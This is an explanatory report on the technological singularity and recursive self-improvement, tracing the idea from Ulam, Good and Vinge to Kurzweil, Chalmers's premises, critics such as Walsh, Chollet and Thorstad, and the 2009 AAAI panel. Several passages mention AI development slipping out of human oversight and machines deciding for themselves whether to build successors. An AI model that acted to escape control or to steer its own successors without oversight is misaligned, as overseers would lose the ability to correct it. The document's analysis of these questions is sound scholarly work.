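# The technological singularity: the case for self-improving machines, the reasons experts doubted it, and how to judge such claims

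## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or follow. In the usual account, it would come about through research on artificial intelligence (AI). Designing AI systems is intellectual work, and a machine good enough at it could design a better machine. That machine could design one better still, and after enough rounds human intelligence would be far behind. Nobody has observed such a process from start to finish. Writers have also used the word "singularity" for several other things, which causes much of the argument about it.

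### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it brings to human life. The acceleration, he wrote, seemed to lead towards some "essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, for instance by growing without limit. The passage doesn't mention intelligent machines, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds.

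I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, brought machines into the claim. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper has a 1965 copyright and is usually cited by that year. In the passage that Vinge and most later writers quote, Good defined the machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations leave out.

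Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, gave the idea its present name. At a symposium that NASA sponsored in 1993, he described the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". He had met this problem as a writer, because authors who extrapolated technology carefully kept reaching a future they could not describe. His claim was about superhuman intelligence, whether it came from AI, large computer networks that might "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Engineers would prove unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance curves would level off, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway.

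Many readers now associate the word "singularity" with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His emphasis differs from Vinge's. Kurzweil started from his "law of accelerating returns", under which technology continues biological evolution and speeds up as it goes, and he expected people to merge with their machines rather than fall behind them. Both men gave dates for their forecasts.

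### Three ideas under one name

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, including a crisis caused by growing complexity and even the point at which technological growth begins to slow. He thought the three major groupings were accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, meaning intelligence well above the human range. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, had already drawn the same division on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, where he gave each idea a modest core and a strong version.

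*Accelerating change* is the view that advances in technology speed up later advances, so people who judge the future by their own recent past will expect too little. The strong version holds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so future inventions can be dated fairly precisely. This sense of "singularity" is mostly Kurzweil's.

The core claim of Vinge's *prediction horizon* is that minds better than ours will produce a future different in kind from anything we know. The strong version says that nobody can predict anything about that future, because you would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could always predict its moves could play at its level.

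I. J. Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

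He called the three logically distinct, and it is easy to construct cases where one holds without another. Computing power could double every two years for a century because societies keep training more engineers and building more factories. That would be accelerating change without an intelligence explosion, since people would still do all the designing. Sandberg gives a simple model of a horizon without acceleration, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level. The machines eventually cross the rather narrow human range, which might shock people who had ignored the differences between one stupid machine and another, but their progress never speeds up. An intelligence explosion could also begin after most technology had stagnated for decades, since it requires only that machines become good at one kind of work.

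The strong versions of these ideas conflict. Someone who extends the present trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, makes a forecast that the strong horizon claim rules out and assumes a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. Evidence for one idea may therefore be weak evidence for another. Falling computer prices, for example, bear directly on accelerating change but only weakly on whether AI research could come to drive itself. The rest of this report deals mainly with the intelligence explosion, because researchers can examine the parts of its mechanism and because it is the version AI companies and their critics now argue about.

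### Recursive self-improvement and its degrees

The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems improve AI systems, and each gain raises the ability to make the next. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term and asks what "self" means in it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, uses the word in a purely structural sense, to mean only that the process refers back to itself. The idea does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a process spread across AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing equipment, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research and development operation, including its people, as the system that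 improves.

But "recursive" excludes a lot. *ReSI* (2026) sets out the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between self-modification, improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which each new version is better at optimising the versions after it. A chess program that plays itself for a month improves within a fixed algorithm, getting much better at chess without getting any better at designing chess programs.

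How much people still do is a matter of degree. Three degrees will serve for most purposes:

- **AI helps human researchers.** This is old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.
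- **AI does most of the research under human direction.** People set the goals, judge the results and decide what to build, while AI systems carry out most of the work in between.
- **AI builds its successor alone.** The systems choose what to try, run the experiments, train the new model and hand over to it. This is "full" recursive self-improvement, which needs no human input.

Self-improvement is a matter of degree. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises a continuum described by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It starts with people writing all the code, as they did before 2023. Next come chatbots that help with coding, then agents that write code themselves, then agents that delegate work to other agents. At the far end, agents design and train their successors. A preprint from researchers in China, which Live Science covered in *Could AI ever build itself*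 before peer review, uses five levels instead. Systems high on that scale also improve their own methods of improvement.

Companies disagree about how much AI involvement counts as recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune, some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only full autonomy. One company could therefore announce recursive self-improvement and another deny it, even though both were doing much the same thing. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, complains that these meanings get blurred. The employee opposes letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, but regards using AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice in the field.

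The degree of autonomy is also a poor guide to the strength of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a separate quantity for this, "closure", which is roughly how much of the potential gain from better AI makes it through development to the next system. Closure can be high even with many people involved, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently, and it can be low in a fully automated laboratory if most of what the machines produce fails testing.

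### The four links

Good's passage runs several claims together. An intelligence explosion needs all of these:

1. Machines can do AI research.
2. Their doing it speeds progress.
3. The speed-up outruns the rising difficulty of the work.
4. The process continues far past human ability.

AI research involves more than writing code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* lists the generation, evaluation and implementation of successive improvements, and cautions that changing one component does not necessarily make the whole system a better researcher. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That seems too strict as a condition for any self-improvement loop, since a system could form one by improving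 only its software, but it is a reasonable description of what a system would need to keep going for long without people.

Even if machines can do research, progress may not speed up, because research is only part of what goes into a new system. Uplift measures how much more a researcher or company gets done with AI than without it. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. A programmer who writes code three times as fast with AI has a large uplift, but the acceleration factor may barely change if the team then spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

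The length of the wait depends on what the machines are improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and ways of running models, and the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which factories need many months to adopt and produce in quantity. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, and a new factory takes years. The three researchers expect the software loop to start first because its work is all virtual and AI companies have direct access to it.

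Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so each new generation of machines would face harder problems than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calls this "frontier hardness". Whether machines improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty depends on the returns to research, usually written *r*. This is the number of times that algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of computing power yields) doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much of it. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of input more than doubles efficiency, so research goes more than twice as fast and the next doubling of input takes less time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

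Even if the believers are right about all of that, the process could still stop early. Sandberg describes how this could happen if the world held only a finite stock of useful facts. Knowledge would follow a logistic curve, growing exponentially at first, then levelling off towards a ceiling as new facts became harder to find. That ceiling need not be far above human ability, and if it were only slightly above, a burst of progress would be followed by a plateau. Davidson and colleagues think there is much more room for improvement. They estimate that better software alone could have the same effect as a ten-trillion-fold increase in computing power, or about four jumps of the size that separated OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The conversion into jumps assumes that the recent relation between computing power and capability continues to hold, which is a strong assumption over so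 large a range.

### Fast, self-sustaining and infinite

People who say the loop "takes off" may mean any of three things, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose human researchers double algorithmic efficiency every 12 months. AI then takes over the work, the next doubling takes only three months, and from that point nobody adds money, chips or staff.

| Each later doubling takes | What happens | Kind of loop |
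|---|---|---|
| a quarter longer than the one before | The eighth doubling, which begins nearly four years in, takes over 14 months | Fast, but fading |
| the same three months | Efficiency grows 16-fold every year, indefinitely | Self-sustaining |
| a fifth less time than the one before | The doubling times add up to 15 months, so an endless number of doublings fits into 15 months | Self-sustaining, with a mathematical singularity |

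The cases correspond to an equation that Sandberg discusses, in which knowledge *X* grows at the rate *gX*<sup>φ</sup>, where *g* is a constant. If φ is below 1, each doubling of *X* takes longer than the last. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and *X* reaches infinity at a finite date.

The three loops would look much alike in their first months, so early measurements are hard to interpret. Hyperdimensional quotes a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice an earlier rate. A doubling is compatible with every row of the table, and also with no strong loop if the company's spending on computing power grew quickly enough over the same period. The term "intelligence explosion" does not distinguish the loops either. Davidson and colleagues apply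 it to any feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast, set no threshold for "very fast", and allow that an explosion could happen without further acceleration once AI had replaced the human researchers.

Sandberg wrote that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and he regretted that the name "singularity" had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Kurzweil said that growth rates would stay finite. When a growth equation reaches infinity in a particular year, it is sensible to conclude that something it leaves out, such as the time a training run takes or the supply of chips, must limit growth before then. The equation may still describe growth quite well until that limit takes effect. The objection that nothing physical grows without limit is correct, but growth could stay finite and still take machines far beyond human ability.

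## The argument from premises, and the objections to it

The oldest case for an intelligence explosion uses no measurements. It reasons from a few general claims about machines and intelligence to minds far beyond ours. People were making this argument long before any machine could do research. The timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists Turing as a forerunner. In 1951, he thought that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good described the mechanism in 1959, some years before his better-known paper.

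### From Good's passage to a sequence of machines

Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. The first claim is true by Good's definition of the machine, but it doesn't follow that there would be an explosion, so Gizmodo was too generous in calling the argument a "simple and elegant proof". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) singles out the word "unquestionably" for this reason. In its models, the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if one part of the process holds up the rest.

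In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled part of the gap. He reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, it could therefore design one more intelligent than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good had left this repetition implicit.

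Repeated improvement alone does not show that machines will far surpass people. Each machine can be more capable than the last while all of them stay below a ceiling, just as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on keeps rising but never reaches 2. The improvements must also stay large enough for long enough.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises, each of which holds only if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities:

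- **Equivalence:** before long, there will be AI.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

He defined the timing loosely, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He called possible obstacles "defeaters", such as wars, shortages, bans and a lack of interest in building such machines.

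Chalmers offered two arguments for equivalence. First, the brain seems to be a machine, and if engineers could simulate it closely enough, the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. John Searle and other philosophers objected that such a system might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers set this aside by defining intelligence through behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The critics who matter most for the rest of the argument accept equivalence or come close to it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be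 Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

The case for extension depends on whether the method people use to build the first AI is easy to improve. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more faithfully gives you the same brain. Chalmers thought a learning algorithm was different because engineers can usually improve the algorithm or train it for longer. He expected people to reach AI either by a method that is easy to improve or by one that would soon lead to such a method.

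The amplification premise draws on Good's argument, which rests on what Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

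He also tried to make the argument without the word "intelligence", since many researchers doubt that it names a single measurable thing. He needed only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build systems that program better still. If other abilities rise along with it, they will explode too, but he left open how many would. An explosion in programming ability might also increase scientific ability while leaving wisdom almost unchanged.

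### The proportionality premise in numbers

Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and illustrated them with a series of gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The table below compares that series with two others, all starting at an intelligence of 100. In all three, every machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number |
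|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

With constant gains, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th generation, but if the gains halve each generation, it never reaches 122. Walsh similarly says that a system could improve itself an infinite number of times and never get beyond doubling its intelligence. His figure assumes a modest first gain. When each absolute gain is half the one before, the total gain approaches twice the first, so the ceiling depends on the size of the first gain.

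The last column shows that diminishing returns don't always impose a ceiling, though people often treat the two as the same. The gains shrink at every step, but slowly enough that intelligence has no upper limit. It would take about 620 generations to double. This series and the halving one are identical for the first two generations. A critic therefore has to show how fast returns diminish, and a believer has to show that they diminish slowly or not at all.

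Even with ever faster computers, the halving series produces only a limited gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky argued in 1996 that if AI designers double computing speed every two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion", and it would fit an unlimited number of generations into four years. If each generation also brought half the gain in intelligence of the last, the machines at the end of the four years would be unimaginably fast but only about a fifth more intelligent than at the start. As Chalmers says, that might matter a great deal, but it isn't the intelligence explosion Good described.

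### Objections that the loop cannot start

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the published criticism by subject, such as growth assumptions, bottlenecks and limits on self-improvement. To judge the self-improvement loop, it is more useful to ask what would happen to it if a given critic were right. The loop might never start, might start and then fade, or might continue at a limited speed.

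One of the strongest objections, according to Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, implies that self-improvement would never start. He says that believers confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. Human researchers had made every improvement to the algorithms, and had made them slowly. People also find it far easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general.

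This was a fair description of AI in the mid-2010s. It no longer holds in its strict form, since *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI has found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. These examples are minor, but they show that machines can contribute to the methods that produce them. Walsh's distinction is still useful, and according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky built it into his definition of recursive self-improvement. So a high score on a task is no evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun unless the task is part of AI research.

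Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a tipping point. It's one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to us, and he sees no reason why passing it should set off a runaway. He says the argument assumes its conclusion if it assumes that people are clever enough to build the machine that starts the process. But the argument can work without treating the human level as special. Chalmers allowed that the recursion might start with a system well below us overall, as long as it could design something better than itself. The threshold is then some level of design ability, and Walsh is right that nobody can show by reasoning alone that people are able to build a system that meets it.

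François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning software, went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

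Yudkowsky answers that we don't face all possible problems. He is more interested in how general a method is across the problems we do face, which a coin that may be biased can illustrate. A simple rule, due to Laplace, estimates the probability of heads as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two-thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than one that always assumes 73% heads, and it loses little if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, because they would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, while the rule would learn only that a third of the flips are heads. Generality comes in degrees, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people have the highest degree possible. This reply seems decisive against Chollet's use of the theorem, though not against the rest of his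 essay.

Chollet's better argument is that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A clever person born 10,000 years ago had few words, no writing and little to learn from, and so achieved little. He inferred that a superhuman brain placed in our world would do no better than a smart contemporary human, since people with very high IQs don't take over the world or solve every outstanding problem. Yudkowsky replied that the differences between human brains are tiny compared with the differences that are possible. He argued that nobody could have worked out what humans would do from the fact that the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket. He added that a mind may need some experience of its environment, but not much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, surpassed all human Go knowledge in three days by playing against itself.

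The Go example is weaker than it looks. Go has exact rules, games take very little computing to simulate, and the winner is clear at the end. AI research has none of these advantages, because experiments need expensive computers and the results are often hard to judge. AlphaGo Zero shows that the human record needn't be a limit where practice takes little computing and scoring is perfect, but it doesn't show how much of research meets those conditions.

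Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole designs AI, using books, computers and thousands of specialists, so no single machine could build its own superior any more than a single person could. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a similar line between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of, for example, technological artefacts. Yudkowsky objected that single agents sometimes beat large groups. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. But having a crowd choose chess moves is an unusually bad way to use many minds, and science divides its labour far better. A more important objection is that Chollet's argument works mainly against an isolated machine. An AI system inside an AI company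 would have the libraries, software and computers that civilisation has already built, and there could be many copies of it.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might prevent it, or the machines might see that creating their successors was not in their interest. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create a greater one might overcome this obstacle, but perhaps only if it came first, because other AI+ systems might otherwise hold it back.

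### Objections that the loop soon fades

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most thorough case against amplification. He allows that machines might improve themselves for a while, but argues that no one has given good reason to expect the improvement to continue until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers such sustained improvement so unlikely at the outset that we should need very strong evidence to believe in it.

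Chalmers gave thin evidence for proportionality. He observed that Alan Turing differed only slightly in design ability from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad makes two criticisms of this argument, and both seem right. The first is that it relies on a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The second is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's computers couldn't design anything at all, so the example is little evidence for what a chain of designers could do.

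Thorstad's main positive reason to expect fading is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, for example, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they got fewer than one. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves, regardless of who is working on them.

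Yudkowsky would dispute that last step. Chollet too had claimed that science advances at a steady, linear pace despite all its new tools, and in MIRI's reply Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human institutions. People have small brains, communicate slowly and must educate every new scientist from scratch, whereas a machine could copy what it knows. Machines will face the same slowdown if it comes from the problems themselves, but may avoid it if it comes from human limits. The drug figures can't show which is the cause, since approvals also depend on regulators and the cost of trials. Thorstad allows that part of the decline comes from the growing stock of knowledge each researcher must master, and that machines would handle this better, but he insists that the rest would remain.

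Even if improvements keep getting harder to make, self-improvement need not fade, because better machines may still outpace the rising difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how much a one-unit increase in the capabilities of one generation adds to the next, which puts the proportionality thesis in measurable form. Thorstad set out to show that the thesis's defenders haven't justified it, and he succeeded, but he hasn't shown that it is false.

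Thorstad has a stronger case against Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers the other well-known philosophical defence. Bostrom wrote that intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimisation power", or skilled design effort, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of progress. If a machine's design effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom based the assumption of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he supposed had taken roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists who found that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so by that measure recalcitrance was rising.

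Thorstad also argues, less convincingly, that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, so exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power. Otherwise, he says, we would have to conclude that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, when transistor counts rose by that factor. But whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go programs are usually rated on the Elo scale, where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Walsh and Chalmers both note that a change of scale can turn an explosion into steady progress. Thorstad's argument requires a measure of design ability, which chess ratings don't provide.

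The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes a more recent version of the fading argument. He asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, meaning where the signal for improvement comes from. Developers now train models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, mainly in mathematics and code, and reward the text that leads to correct answers. Salvaggio accepts that this has produced real gains, but he doubts that it will produce the other abilities that research needs, such as choosing a hypothesis, recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. Because AI agents are many copies of the same trained model, they also tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares this kind of closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, which picks up its own sound until only noise is left.

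This worry about the signal applies even if the loop doesn't need a single self. But the loop doesn't have to be closed. Experiments, users and human researchers can all judge new models, and they bring in information that the models don't already contain. His objection is therefore strong against full recursive self-improvement in tasks that machines can't check, but much weaker against a company where AI does most of the work and people still judge the results.

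### Objections that limit speed or reach

If one part of a process can't go faster, it limits how much faster the whole can go. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit. The remaining tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. AI research has slow parts of this kind, such as building chip factories and power supplies.

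Yudkowsky disputed Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. He imagined researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who still had to wait for ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might then go 50 times faster instead of 1,000. By Thorstad's arithmetic, a fiftyfold speed-up means that about 2% of the work can't be sped up. In Thorstad's own example the share is 10%, which limits the speed-up to tenfold. Neither percentage is a measurement, and the two men weren't discussing the same process, but they agree that the work that can't be sped up limits the overall gain. Yudkowsky also expects intelligent agents to find ways around bottlenecks, as the world economy has often done.

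The laws of physics also limit intelligence, but people dispute how far that limit is above the human level. Chalmers saw little reason to think that human intelligence is near the limit. Walsh accepts this, but adds that we have equally little reason to assume the limit is far above us.

His argument from computational complexity is more specific. For some problems, the work needed grows exponentially with the problem's size. Suppose that adding one item to a schedule doubles the time a computer needs to find the best arrangement. A computer a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because doubling 20 times multiplies the work by roughly a million. Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, however fast the computer. Walsh concedes that these results mostly concern the worst case, and that much of AI consists of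 finding good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in theory. But he maintains that for some problems even the approximations must be poor. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* mentions a related limit, that the world's complexity makes much of it unpredictable to any mind.

Such limits would leave superintelligent machines, like people, unable to do some things. They would threaten the self-improvement loop only if designing better AI were one of the intractable problems. People have improved AI for decades without solving the design problem exactly, so a machine would only need to be better at it than people are.

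The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt, about whether one system could race ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations across the economy, which firms copy, buy and sell, so no group stays far ahead for long. He thought a small project would need an insight of unprecedented value to outgrow the rest of the world in a few weeks. Yudkowsky thought the precedents were misleading because the human brain that produced those innovations had stayed the same, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be changing the source of the innovations.

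He developed this answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which frames the question in terms of returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much ability a mind gains from the thought and computing power it uses to improve itself. Part of his evidence is the growth of the human brain. Natural selection should favour larger brains only while their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. In MIRI's reply, he summarises his conclusion that the marginal returns to brain size rose over the last few million years, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving as well. This is some evidence against the view that the returns to intelligence must diminish as it grows. But it comes from a single lineage, and it concerns what brains did for survival and reproduction, which is very different from what an AI system could do for AI research.

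Hanson could also be right even if the self-improvement loop works. If many companies improved their AI systems while copying one another, the systems might go through an intelligence explosion together, without any one getting far ahead. He disputes the sudden, local version, in which a single machine far outpaces the rest of the world.

### Possible, but at no particular speed

None of these critics has found a contradiction in the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad says his reasons don't make it physically impossible. Chalmers's version of the argument identifies the premises a sceptic could deny, and sceptics usually deny proportionality. It doesn't establish how fast the process would go. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and every generation gains 10%, it takes 49 generations. At three months per generation that is about 12 years, and at two years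 per generation it is close to a century. If every generation gains 50%, it takes only 12 generations, or three years at three months each. Good's premises and Chalmers's are equally consistent with all of these timelines. Choosing between them requires evidence from actual AI research about how much each generation adds to the next and how long a generation takes.

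## Why AI researchers were sceptical in 2008 and 2009

Reasoning from premises does not settle how fast machines would improve themselves, and the people who build AI systems should be better able to judge. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest major scientific society, brought a group of them together for its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Most members doubted that an intelligence explosion or a singularity was coming, but they published very little of their reasoning. Other sceptics explained their views at more length in the same two years, though the quality of their arguments varies a good deal.

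### The panel and the Asilomar meeting

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then AAAI's president, commissioned the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including whether machines might match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people would lose control of them. The written charge mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity by name. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that AI researchers would have to make some kind of statement sooner or later, because so many other people were talking about intelligent machines.

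AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. They included the Carnegie Mellon University machine-learning professor Tom Mitchell, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. These specialists were judging a claim whose best-known advocates, Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky, were not on the panel.

The members worked in three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control, which dealt with the intelligence explosion. Milind Tambe's group was to study potentially disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz's group covered ethical and legal questions.

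After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. (The New York Times gives the date as 25 February.) Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss new techniques for altering genetic material. But in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they warned against taking the comparison with the 1975 meeting too far. The biologists had needed to act urgently, because they could already modify genes and had recently suspended some of their own experiments. AI researchers saw no such emergency in their field.

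### What the panel concluded

Horvitz and Selman published the interim report in August 2009. They described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They gave no dates for any major advance, although Tambe's group had been asked to consider timing.

The New York Times reported from interviews that the researchers generally doubted that highly centralised superintelligences were possible, or that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. An intelligence explosion does not require either scenario, and could also happen across many companies at once.

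McAllester's group suggested that AI researchers tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and direct attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. Press coverage did not help to reassure the public. The New York Times described researchers debating whether to limit their own work, under a headline about scientists worrying that machines may outsmart man. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panel members, wrote on his *Computational Complexity* blog (2009) that the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

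Panel members also agreed that it would be valuable to research better methods for understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave. Some asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take. Horvitz and Selman thought such technical work would help people judge how likely and how dangerous each form was.

These requests fit poorly with the advice on public outreach. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could study its likelihood, they had a weak basis for telling the public that it was unlikely. Perhaps they were confident that nothing dramatic would happen soon but much less sure about the longer term. That would have been a reasonable position in 2009, but Horvitz and Selman did not put it that way.

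The panel was more specific about nearer problems, and its concerns have proved largely sound. Its members worried about malicious software that could learn about its victims and then secretly act against them, about who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm, and about machines that express feelings they don't have. They also asked what a criminal might do with a speech synthesiser that could pass for a human.

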